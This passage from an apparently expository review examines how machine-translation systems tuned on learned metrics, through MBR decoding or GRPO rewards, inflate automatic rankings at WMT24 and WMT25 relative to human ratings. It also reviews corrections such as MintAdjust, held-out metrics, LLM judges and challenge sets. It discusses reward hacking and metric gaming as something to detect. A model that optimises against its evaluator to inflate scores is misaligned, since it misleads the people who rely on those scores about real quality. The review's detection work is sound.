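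The penalties make this gap more important. Language and length checks remove the most noticeable failures, but a fluent translation of normal length with one invented detail passes both. He et al. say their rules can't reliably detect hallucinations (content with no basis in the source), which might still drive over-optimisation.

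## Observation of competing systems: the WMT shared tasks

Each year many teams enter systems in WMT's general translation task, and the organisers rank the entries first with metrics and then with human raters. Only some teams tune their systems on learned metrics. If such tuning inflates scores, the tuned systems should rank higher with metrics than with human raters. Although this comparison covers strong systems built to win, it can't isolate a cause as the decoding experiments can, because the entries also differ in model size, training data and much else.

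### How WMT ranks the entries

The automatic ranking, AutoRank, exists mainly to save money. WMT24 had 242 sets of translations across 11 language pairs, more than the organisers could pay people to rate. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, therefore scored every system with two metrics, the reference-free CometKiwi-DA-XL and the reference-based MetricX-23-XL. They converted each metric's scores to a scale from 1 (best) to N (worst), where N is the number of systems in that language pair:

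1 + (N − 1) × (best score − system's score) / (best score − worst score)

AutoRank is the average of the CometKiwi and MetricX results. Suppose the CometKiwi scores of 20 systems range from 0.55 to 0.75. A system that scores 0.70 gets 1 + 19 × 0.05/0.20 = 5.75. If it gets 3.25 from MetricX, its AutoRank is 4.5. A system must be first, or very nearly first, on both metrics to get an AutoRank of 1.0.

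The organisers sent output from roughly 10 to 15 systems per language pair to human raters, who used ESA for nine pairs and MQM for English–German and Japanese–Chinese. WMT reports MQM as a negative number, so higher is better. The organisers then tested which differences between systems were statistically significant. A system's human rank is a range, such as 3–4, when the tests can't separate it from its neighbours. The entries include the human reference translation.

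### Tower-v2 at WMT24

Unbabel, which develops COMET, entered the 70-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2, a language model specialised for translation. It selected its output by MBR decoding with COMET. Its AutoRank was 1.0 in all 11 language pairs, but the raters' results were mixed:

| Language pair | Next-best AutoRank | Tower's human rank | Tower's human score | Best other machine system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
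| Czech–Ukrainian | 1.7 | 3–4 | 92.2 | Claude 3.5, 93.0 |
| English–Czech | 2.1 | 2 | 91.6 | Claude 3.5, 91.2 |
| English–German (MQM) | 1.8 | 2–9 | −1.9 | GPT-4, −1.6 |
| English–Spanish | 1.9 | 5–9 | 88.9 | Dubformer, 93.4 |
| English–Hindi | 1.2 | 1–4 | 90.5 | TranssionMT, 91.3 |
| English–Icelandic | 2.3 | 4 | 80.2 | Dubformer, 84.3 |
| English–Japanese | 1.4 | 7 | 89.7 | Online-B, 91.1 |
| English–Russian | 1.9 | 3–5 | 88.1 | Dubformer, 89.1 |
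| English–Ukrainian | 1.8 | 1–2 | 89.8 | Claude 3.5, 90.5 |
| English–Chinese | 1.7 | 2–4 | 89.6 | GPT-4, 89.6 |
| Japanese–Chinese (MQM) | 1.7 | 4–8 | −1.9 | Claude 3.5, −1.4 |

Tower had the highest human score among machine systems only in English–Czech. Kocmi and colleagues still count it as a winner in eight language pairs, because they group systems into clusters and call every machine system in the top cluster a winner. Counting Tower as a winner is generous in English–Japanese, where five other machine systems scored higher.

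Tower was nevertheless a very good system. When the machine systems in each language pair are ranked by human score, Tower's average rank over the 11 pairs is 3.2. Claude 3.5, which the organisers name as the best system overall because it won nine pairs, averages 3.4. AutoRank therefore gave Tower a clear lead even though the two systems' average human ranks were close. This is consistent with metric bias, but it doesn't establish reward hacking, because WMT had no ratings of Tower's output without MBR decoding.

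Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Tower did so well on AutoRank because both used "the same metric (COMET)". AutoRank in fact combined CometKiwi with MetricX, but COMET and CometKiwi are similar enough that metric interference remains a plausible explanation. Tower's AutoRank score of 1.0 means that it also came first or almost first on MetricX, which is outside the COMET family. Either the advantage from selecting with COMET carries over to MetricX, perhaps through the rating data they share, or some of Tower's lead was real. Unbabel researchers later found evidence of inflation in their own system. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) reported that its COMET scores for individual English–Chinese segments were distorted relative to the human ratings. Tower's fall doesn't support the claim about fluency, because Tower is the Unbabel entry that Flamich and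 colleagues found stronger on accuracy than on fluency.

A larger fall occurred in English–Czech in the same competition. Charles University's CUNI-GA system had an AutoRank of 2.3, fourth among the 15 machine systems that people rated, but raters put it twelfth. Another entry from the same university, CUNI-DocTransformer, had a worse AutoRank of 4.4 but scored two points higher with raters. The organisers' discussion of the results does not mention this reversal.

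### A new AutoRank and a new leader at WMT25

The WMT25 organisers combined five scores to make AutoRank harder to game. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) lists them as CometKiwi-XL, xCOMET-XL, MetricX-24 and two versions of GEMBA, which prompts a general language model to rate translations. One version used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and the other used Cohere's Command A.

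They also changed the arithmetic. Under the 2024 formula, one terrible system could squeeze all the others together. In English–German, for example, one system that people rated had an AutoRank of 11.9 and the other 16 lay between 1.0 and 3.8. The 2025 version computes, for each metric,

z = (score − median) / (best score − 25th percentile)

and averages z over the metrics before converting the result to a scale from 1 to N. First place now requires only the best average.

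This time AutoRank put Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system built on the Hunyuan language model, first in 15 of 16 language pairs, often by a wide margin. In English–Russian it scored 1.0 and the next system 4.2, a larger gap than between second place and tenth. Human raters put it first among machine systems only in English–Korean. They put it second in three pairs, third to fifth in nine, seventh in English–Japanese, and near or at the bottom in Egyptian Arabic and Bhojpuri. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model from Google, did best with raters, reaching the top cluster in 14 pairs.

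Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it with GRPO, using xCOMET-XXL and a version of GEMBA as rewards. Three of the five scores in AutoRank were therefore closely related to its rewards, and a fourth, CometKiwi-XL, belongs to the same family as xCOMET. Kocmi and colleagues say that this may explain the gap between the two rankings, but their conclusion attributes the gap to metric bias in MBR decoding, a method they do not list for this system. Raters still judged Shy-hunyuan-MT the best system in the track for small open models in 10 language pairs, so training on these rewards had not badly damaged its translation quality.

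### Which other systems rose or fell

The average places below come from the organisers' tables, with the machine systems in each language pair ranked once by AutoRank and once by human score. Tied systems each get the average of the places they cover. The averages leave out Bhojpuri and Maasai, for which AutoRank used only a string metric, and Egyptian Arabic, which needs separate treatment.

| System | Method its developers declared | Pairs | Place by AutoRank | Place by raters |
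| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | GRPO with xCOMET-XXL and GEMBA | 13 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| CommandA-WMT | preference tuning, MBR decoding with MetricX | 13 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| Laniqo | preference tuning, MBR decoding, QE | 11 | 13.9 | 17.4 |
| GemTrans | reinforcement learning with metric-based rewards | 13 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Wenyiil | preference tuning, MBR decoding, QE | 10 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Algharb | GRPO, MBR decoding | 10 | 8.4 | 6.2 |
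| UvA-MT | fine-tuning on synthetic data | 12 | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general model, nothing declared | 13 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | general model, nothing declared | 13 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | general model, nothing declared | 11 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Claude 4 | general model, nothing declared | 13 | 10.3 | 6.2 |

Four of the six systems that declared MBR decoding or reinforcement learning did worse with human raters than with AutoRank, while all four general models did better with raters. This is roughly what one would expect if tuning on metrics inflates scores.

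Algharb is the main counterexample. It used both GRPO and MBR decoding, yet in English–Chinese it ranked fourth by AutoRank and first with human raters. Its team didn't name the metrics it used in its summary for WMT, so they may have had less in common with AutoRank than Shy-hunyuan-MT's rewards did. Raters also agreed poorly in this language pair. On a set of translations that all of them scored, the average correlation between two raters was only 0.23.

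UvA-MT fell as far as the tuned systems, although its team declared no use of metrics in decoding or as a reward. Part of the fall was unrelated to metrics, because about 96% of the words in its English–Serbian output were in the Latin alphabet. The task required Cyrillic, and some raters marked every word as an error for that reason.

Some of Shy-hunyuan-MT's fall is also to be expected, because the system that tops an imperfect ranking has probably benefited from its errors. Gemini leads the human ranking with an average place of 1.7 and falls 0.8 places, to 2.5, by AutoRank, while Shy-hunyuan-MT leads AutoRank and falls 2.5 places in the human ranking. Random error alone should make both leaders fall by similar amounts, so the difference suggests that it does not explain all of Shy-hunyuan-MT's fall, though one system on each side is weak evidence.

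Two entries that covered a single language pair or a single language also ranked higher by AutoRank than by human rating. Kaze-MT sampled 512 Japanese–Chinese translations from existing Qwen models, without fine-tuning, and chose among them by combining the rankings of CometKiwi, MetricX-24 and a third QE metric. It ranked fourth by AutoRank and ninth with human raters. In2x, which used MBR decoding, ranked second by AutoRank in both English–Japanese and Japanese–Chinese, but raters placed it twelfth and about tenth, respectively.

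### The same model before and after tuning

Comparing different teams' systems mixes the effect of tuning with the quality of the underlying model. Two WMT25 entries allow a better comparison because the organisers also entered their base models. CommandA-WMT was built on Command A, and GemTrans, Google Translate's entry, was built on Gemma 3 using reward models based on reference-based and QE metrics. The averages cover the language pairs in which people rated both the entry and its base model, again without Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Maasai.

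| Base model and tuned system | Pairs | AutoRank place, before and after | Raters' place, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command A, CommandA-WMT | 6 | 10.9 → 3.2 | 10.1 → 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, GemTrans | 5 | 13.6 → 7.5 | 12.8 → 10.2 |

Human raters ranked both tuned systems above their base models, but by less than half as many places as AutoRank did. On the ESA scale, CommandA-WMT scored an average of 2.4 points higher than Command A across five language pairs, and GemTrans scored 1.3 points higher than Gemma. Each tuned system did worse than its base model with raters in one pair, Czech–German for CommandA-WMT and English–Czech for GemTrans, even though its AutoRank improved there.

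This looks like metric bias on top of a real improvement. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the developers changed several things at once. GemTrans was also trained on synthetic translations, and CommandA-WMT reasoned step by step before giving its final translation. CommandA-WMT had a second advantage in AutoRank because one of the five scores came from Command A, the model it was built on.

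GemTrans's developers could make translations more literal or more creative by changing the mix of rewards. They entered the creative version as their main system because they expected raters to like natural-sounding text, though they acknowledged that accuracy might suffer. A researcher who re-annotated 40 English–Serbian documents found exceptionally idiomatic wording in 5.7% of GemTrans's words, compared with 4.2% in the human translation and 3.6% in Gemini's. Errors covered 9.6% of GemTrans's words and 5.8% of Gemini's, but many of GemTrans's were errors of grammatical agreement, so it didn't simply trade accuracy for fluency. One annotator's judgements of one language can't establish how the rewards affected translation into other languages.

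### Egyptian Arabic

In English–Egyptian Arabic, systems that AutoRank placed higher tended to rank lower with raters, with a rank correlation of about −0.27 over the 18 machine systems. Raters gave Command A 74.0 points out of 100 and CommandA-WMT 34.6, although CommandA-WMT had the better AutoRank score, 4.1 against 8.6. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first by AutoRank, but raters gave it 3.2. They gave 3.2 and 1.4 to Algharb and Wenyiil, which ranked higher with raters than by AutoRank in other language pairs.

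Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety. The guidelines required raters to give 0 to text in the wrong language, whereas QE metrics usually receive no information about which language the user wanted. The failure resembles the wrong-language outputs in the training experiments, but its cause is less certain. Tuning on any data in standard Arabic could have produced it, whether or not a metric was used, and AutoRank would not have detected it in either case.

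The organisers also found that copying the source does not inflate CometKiwi-XL scores, although it did inflate other reference-free scores in Liu and colleagues' training runs. Reference translations averaged 0.55 and copied source texts 0.23. Texts with a copied first half and a properly translated second half scored 0.38, about the same as half a translation on its own.

### What the organisers changed

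WMT's two preliminary reports, published before the human results, show growing concern about automatic rankings. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*, told participants that the human ranking was superior and would replace the automatic one. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, opened by warning that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use QE reranking or MBR decoding.

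Adding language-model judges to AutoRank did not solve the problem, because some teams had already used GEMBA as a reward. WMT itself encourages some interference. The WMT25 organisers published CometKiwi scores for the training data to help teams filter it, and then used a larger CometKiwi model to rank the results.

AutoRank's errors affect which systems receive human evaluation. In 2025, the organisers chose the top eight systems in the small open-model track by AutoRank, then filled the other places from the remaining systems in AutoRank order. Drops from the metric ranking to the human ranking are therefore easier to observe than rises, because a system that the metrics underrated could miss human evaluation altogether, while an overrated one would be included.

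WMT26 is due to drop preselection by metrics. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would rate every system. WMT (2026) allows an exception for obviously bad outliers and plans contrastive evaluation. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) concerns such a protocol, in which people evaluate several translations at once. The results are not yet available. WMT has scheduled the conference for 28–29 October 2026, and *Pearmut* (2026), a paper on human evaluation, lists the findings as forthcoming.

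In another change, WMT says the references for its 2026 metrics task will be machine translations that people have post-edited or that an automatic process has selected and reviewed. If that process relies on a learned metric, the references will partly reflect what that metric scores highly, and other metrics will then score translations against them.

### What would support a causal reading

The systems that led AutoRank at WMT24 and WMT25 were both built or run using learned metrics, and both lost their lead when people rated the translations. The case that using these metrics caused the fall would be stronger if systems fell further the more closely their reward matched the metrics in AutoRank. Removing the related metrics from AutoRank should then shrink the fall, and systems tuned on unrelated measures should fall less. If people rated every system and the untuned ones fell as often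 as the tuned ones, the case would look much weaker.

Testing this requires fuller disclosure of how systems used metrics. Eleven WMT25 teams reported MBR decoding and nine reported QE separately, but their summaries often omit which metric they used, and three entries came with no information. The general models' developers may also have used metrics in training without saying so. Because ESA raters don't sort errors into categories, their scores can't show whether a system fell because of accuracy or fluency.

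The most informative comparison would have the same people rate two submissions of one model, one that used a metric for selection or training and one that did not. The GemTrans team came close in 2025 by submitting both its literal and creative versions, but WMT's human ranking includes only one.

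## Methods for evaluating a system tuned on a metric

Having people rate a system before and after tuning is expensive, so most developers judge a tuned system with automatic metrics. They can leave out the metric they tuned on, correct its scores, or use other measures to check whether its scores are inflated. All three methods depend on measures that don't share the tuned metric's errors.

### Direct and indirect interference

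A metric M normally scores a translation h of a source x against a reference r as M(x, h(x), r). In the formal definition by Pombal and colleagues, metric interference makes the translation itself depend on a metric M′:

M(x, h(x; M′), r)

M′ is either M itself or a metric that shares some of its errors. Interference is direct when M′ is used to choose among finished outputs, as in reranking and MBR decoding. It is indirect when M′ is used in training, either to select data or as a training signal. The researchers expected direct interference to distort scores more, and they tested one case of each.

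For the indirect case, they fine-tuned Gemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. One model got a random sample. The other three got the pairs that CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX scored highest without a reference. The metrics chose very different data. Two random samples of this size would share about 640 pairs, but the xCOMET and MetricX selections shared only a few dozen. The English–Chinese results, with the three learned metrics again scoring without references, were:

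| Training data chosen by | chrF | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| random sampling | 24.36 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.57 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 26.13 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.04 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

In one translation direction, each learned metric gave its best score to the model trained on data selected by that metric. This self-preference nearly disappeared in the other three directions (English–German, German–English and Chinese–English), where the CometKiwi-filtered model had the best score on all but one of the 27 measurements. Even xCOMET scored it above the model trained on xCOMET's selection. CometKiwi filtering also raised BLEU and chrF in all four directions, so at least part of its gain was probably real.

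One English–German result looks more like reward hacking. Filtering with xCOMET raised the reference-free xCOMET score from 61.2 to 63.0, while chrF fell from 50.8 to 39.6 and CometKiwi from 65.8 to 59.2. No one rated these translations, so the experiment can't show how much quality changed.

### What MBR decoding does to the scores

For the direct case, the team used the 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2. They sampled 20 candidates per sentence and chose among them by MBR decoding. COMET here means the DA regressor from COMET-22. All the metrics in this table use the human reference except CometKiwi:

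| English–Chinese output | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| MBR decoding with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR decoding with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 |

MBR decoding with COMET improved every learned metric except BLEURT, while chrF fell by 3.48 points. Results were similar with 50 candidates and with the 70-billion-parameter model.

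Pombal and colleagues compared two ways of improving on the small model's greedy output to see which segments caused the disagreement. When they switched to the large model, still with greedy decoding, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of segments. With COMET-based MBR decoding, the metrics moved in the same direction for about 63% of segments, and COMET rose while chrF fell in about a third. A line fitted to the segments shows an average COMET gain of almost 2 points where chrF did not change.

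This pattern alone doesn't prove that the COMET scores were inflated, because chrF also misses real improvements in wording. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with WMT24 human ratings for English–Chinese. They compared both Tower-v2, which had used COMET for MBR decoding, and GPT-4 with four systems that had not used COMET. Relative to the human ratings, COMET's scores were too high for Tower-v2 but not for GPT-4.

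### Why another neural metric is not enough

The usual precaution is to tune on one metric and evaluate with another. In the notation of the theory section, the second metric is M₂ = Q + Z₂. Choosing candidates by the first metric raises M₂ by the real gain in quality plus any increase in error that the two metrics share. In the earlier example with 128 candidates, the tuned metric rose by 3.67 and quality by 1.83. If the second metric is equally accurate and its errors correlate at 0.5 with the first metric's, it rises by 2.75, which overstates the real gain by half.

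The correlation between two metrics doesn't show how many errors they share. Among translations of the same source, COMET's rank correlation was higher with chrF (0.67) than with CometKiwi (0.56). Yet selecting translations by COMET score raised CometKiwi scores and lowered chrF scores. Only a comparison with human ratings can show how much of the agreement between two metrics comes from shared errors and how much from both measuring quality correctly.

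BLEURT's results show that it is hard to choose a safe second metric in advance. In Kovacs and colleagues' averages over 14 language pairs, translations selected with MetricX, MetricX-QE, xCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi-XXL scored lower on BLEURT than greedy output. This agrees with their human evaluation, in which decoding with a single metric did not generally improve quality. In the 2022 decoding experiments, however, BLEURT scored the COMET-QE selections higher, but raters did not prefer them.

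### MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MintAdjust, which estimates what the tuned metric's score would have been without interference. For a system tuned on COMET, it works as follows:

1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET to choose its output, and score each one with COMET, chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
2. Fit a regression model that predicts the COMET score from the other four. The researchers used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees.
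3. Score the translations of every system under comparison, including the tuned one, with the same four metrics.
4. Put those scores into the regression model, and use its prediction in place of the real COMET score.

Suppose that untuned translations with a certain combination of scores on the four other metrics have an average COMET score of 87.4. If a translation from the tuned system has the same four scores but a COMET score of 88.4, MintAdjust lowers its COMET score to 87.4. The method needs no human ratings, but it discards any real improvement that only COMET can detect and keeps any inflation that the other metrics share.

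The researchers tested Tower-v2, which led AutoRank in all 11 language pairs at WMT24 but not the human ranking. They used soft pairwise accuracy, which compares the statistical confidence that one system is better than another under human ratings and under the metric. If a statistical test gives p_h for the human ratings and p_m for the metric, the pair of systems scores 1 − |p_h − p_m|, so values of 0.10 and 0.40 give 0.70. Only pairs that included Tower counted, and its strong rivals were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

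| Ranking by | All pairs with Tower | Tower against strong rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| AutoRank, rebuilt from the four metrics above COMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Across all pairs, MintAdjust has almost no advantage over uncorrected COMET (0.0001). A loss in English–Ukrainian (from 0.814 to 0.715) offsets almost all the gains in other pairs, the largest of which is in English–Japanese (from 0.548 to 0.602).

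Against strong rivals, the advantage is 0.0071. There are only 32 pairs of Tower and a strong rival, so the total gain equals about a quarter of the credit for one pair, and about 60% of it comes from Japanese–Chinese. In six of the 11 language pairs, correction leaves accuracy unchanged to four decimal places, as one would expect if the corrected scores still put Tower ahead of these rivals with near certainty.

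The table also gives direct evidence against simply switching metrics, because none of the four alternatives ranked Tower more accurately than COMET did, even though Tower had used COMET to choose its output.

Accuracy on all pairs rose to 0.8512 when the regression used only reference-based metrics, and to 0.8656 when the researchers also trained it on translations from all the other systems instead of Tower's greedy output. The second result is 0.038 above uncorrected COMET, a much more useful gain. But it was the best of 18 combinations of metrics and training systems, all tested on the same data, so selection probably inflates its score, as it does for the winner of best-of-n sampling. The improvement is unlikely to be pure luck, because limiting the metrics to reference-based ones also gave the best result for each of the other methods compared. A fair test would fix the combination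 first and then apply it to another tuned system, preferably one tuned on a different metric.

As a more direct remedy, Kovacs and colleagues suggest collecting human ratings of MBR outputs and training a new metric on them. They warn that this would be expensive and that the new metric might work only for the translation model and utility metric that produced those outputs.

### Score-difference thresholds

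Researchers often ask how many points a metric must rise before people notice. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, answered this with a private collection of human judgements on 6,530 pairs of systems in 94 languages. They grouped pairs with similar score differences, 300 at a time, and counted how often people preferred the system with the higher score. They then fitted a smooth curve to these shares:

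f(d) = φ₁ / (1 + exp(−φ₂d))

Here d is the score difference, φ₁ is the highest agreement the metric can reach, and φ₂ sets how quickly agreement rises. The table compares the resulting thresholds with the changes that COMET-based MBR decoding produced in English–Chinese.

| Metric | Difference for 80% agreement | Difference for 90% agreement | Change after MBR decoding with COMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
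| COMET-22 | 0.56 | 0.94 | +1.16 |
| CometKiwi | 0.53 | 0.85 | +0.72 |
| BLEURT | 1.07 | 1.73 | −0.34 |
| chrF | 1.63 | 3.05 | −3.48 |

The COMET threshold implies a more than 90% chance that people would prefer the MBR output, but the chrF threshold implies a more than 90% chance that they would prefer the greedy output, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong.

The thresholds fail because they describe how often a given difference reflected a real improvement among past systems, and tuning changes that relationship. If selecting by COMET adds 1.0 point of error to a 1.16-point rise, only 0.16 of the rise is real, and a difference of 0.16 corresponds to less than 60% agreement. Kocmi and colleagues warn against evaluating with a metric that was used for MBR decoding or data filtering.

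Statistical significance doesn't show whether a higher metric score reflects better translation. One study found that a score difference stays about the same as the test set grows, while its p-value falls. An inflated difference therefore looks more convincing on a larger test set.

The thresholds are also becoming outdated. Almost none of the systems used to set them were large language models, and COMET-22's agreement with human raters fell from 81.5% on system pairs from 2019–2021 to 71.1% on pairs from 2022–2023. The researchers give several possible reasons, including harder test sets and newer systems that are closer in quality.

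### String metrics and ensembles

String metrics don't share the errors that learned metrics acquire from rating data, but they are much worse at judging single translations. Kovacs and colleagues correlated metric scores with their raters' MQM penalties, mostly on translations that some metric had selected. Averaged over the six language pairs, Kendall's tau with human references was:

| Metric | Average tau |
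| --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0.08 |
| chrF | 0.08 |
| MetricX | 0.14 |
| BLEURT | 0.15 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.17 |
| average of xCOMET-XXL, xCOMET-XL and COMET-22 | 0.18 |

A fall in chrF can be a false alarm or a sign of a real problem, and Tan and colleagues saw both. In the well-resourced language pairs, string metrics began to fall once the pool exceeded 16 to 32 candidates, although human ratings of the English–Japanese output rose. In English–Icelandic, only the string metrics detected that the output had switched into Chinese.

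The ensemble in the last row is barely better than its best member, probably because all three metrics belong to the same family and share many errors. How the scores are combined may also matter. Pombal and colleagues tested a version of AutoRank that rescales and averages the scores segment by segment. It raised accuracy against Tower's strong rivals from 0.648 to 0.676, but it did not help on all pairs.

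### Language models as judges

A general language model asked to rate translations can be over-optimised in the same way as COMET. Pombal and colleagues used two language models trained as evaluators, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, for MBR decoding in Chinese–English. Choosing translations with Prometheus 2 raised the average Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06 and slightly improved the InstructScore average, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Choosing with InstructScore gave the same pattern.

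Judges also have biases before anyone optimises against them. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists four from earlier research: judges favour the answer shown first, longer answers, and answers from their own model family, and they are less reliable in lower-resource languages. Because they favour longer answers, judges could overlook the padding that reward training sometimes produces. Their lower reliability in lower-resource languages is also a problem because the largest gains reported from metric-based training are in such languages.

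Liu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to judge their trained models and automatically gave the lowest score to any output in the wrong language. *CLewR* (2026), a study of preference-tuned translation models, used GPT-5.1 to give each translation a single score for accuracy and fluency together, which can't show whether tuning improved one at the expense of the other.

A better safeguard is to compare the judge's ratings with human ratings on a smaller sample. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a study of translation from Pali, uses language models to label 3,000 items and compares their labels with the researchers' own on 500. For a tuned system, the sample should come from that system's output, because a judge that matches human ratings on ordinary translations may still misjudge optimised ones.

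### Challenge sets

A challenge set contains translations with known errors, so a developer can test whether a metric or judge detects them. *BabelJudge* generates such items automatically. It damages a reference answer in one of five ways, at one of two severities, and shows the judge both versions in both orders. The items need no human ratings because the undamaged version is better by construction.

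Challenge sets are most useful for choosing held-out measures. If COMET barely penalises a wrong digit, a second metric with the same weakness can't show whether selecting translations by COMET score left wrong digits in the output. But a metric that passes a challenge set may still lead to poor choices among real candidates, as COMET did with numbers even after Amrhein and Sennrich retrained it.

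### A worked evaluation

The baseline for testing whether COMET-based MBR decoding improved the English–Chinese output in Pombal and colleagues' experiment should be greedy output from the same model, scored with the same software. Zouhar and colleagues found that one set of English–German translations scored 0.796 with an outdated version of the COMET package and 0.837 with a current one. That difference is 4.1 points on a 100-point scale, more than four times the threshold for 90% agreement.

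The team should choose its held-out metrics before seeing any scores, so that it can't pick the most flattering one. It can't use COMET, and CometKiwi and xCOMET are too closely related to COMET for their gains to count for much. MetricX and BLEURT are better choices, though not fully independent. A high rank in the WMT metrics task is not a sufficient reason to choose a metric, because the task favours metrics that lean towards accuracy, as Shayegh and colleagues showed. In this case MetricX improves slightly, BLEURT falls slightly and chrF falls sharply, so the metrics don't establish whether translation quality improved.

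The team should next use a program to identify the language of each output, flag empty outputs and unusual lengths, and compare the numbers in each source with those in its translation. Empty output and output in the wrong language should score 0. If such failures are common, the team can reject the system without paying raters.

If overestimates are rare, the team should read the segments in which COMET rose and chrF fell, checking for missing clauses, invented details, and wrong names or digits. A test set of about 2,000 segments contains roughly 670 of these. The team should start with the largest COMET gains, where overestimates are most likely.

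These segments are good for finding faults, but they can't show the average effect. For that, the team could draw 200 segments at random from this group and 200 from the rest, have people rate both versions, and weight the results by group size. If the MQM penalty rises by 0.6 in the first group and falls by 0.2 in the rest, the overall change is

(1/3 × 0.6) − (2/3 × 0.2) = +0.07

so the tuned output is about the same or slightly worse.

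A sample of 400 segments can detect only fairly large differences. If the change in penalty has a standard deviation of 4 points across segments, the average has a standard error of about 0.2, and a true difference below 0.4 could easily go unnoticed. Halving that margin would take about 1,600 segments. The same rater should score both versions of a segment without knowing which is which, and a second rater should rescore some of the segments.

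Any claim that the tuned system translates better needs these human ratings. The ratings should separate accuracy from fluency whenever a learned metric chose the output, because Kovacs and colleagues found that such selection can improve one while damaging the other. If the fluency penalty falls by 0.5 and the accuracy penalty rises by 0.5, the total doesn't change, but a hospital translating dosage instructions should reject the tuned system. The team should decide in advance what counts as success, for example a lower total penalty with no increase in accuracy errors.
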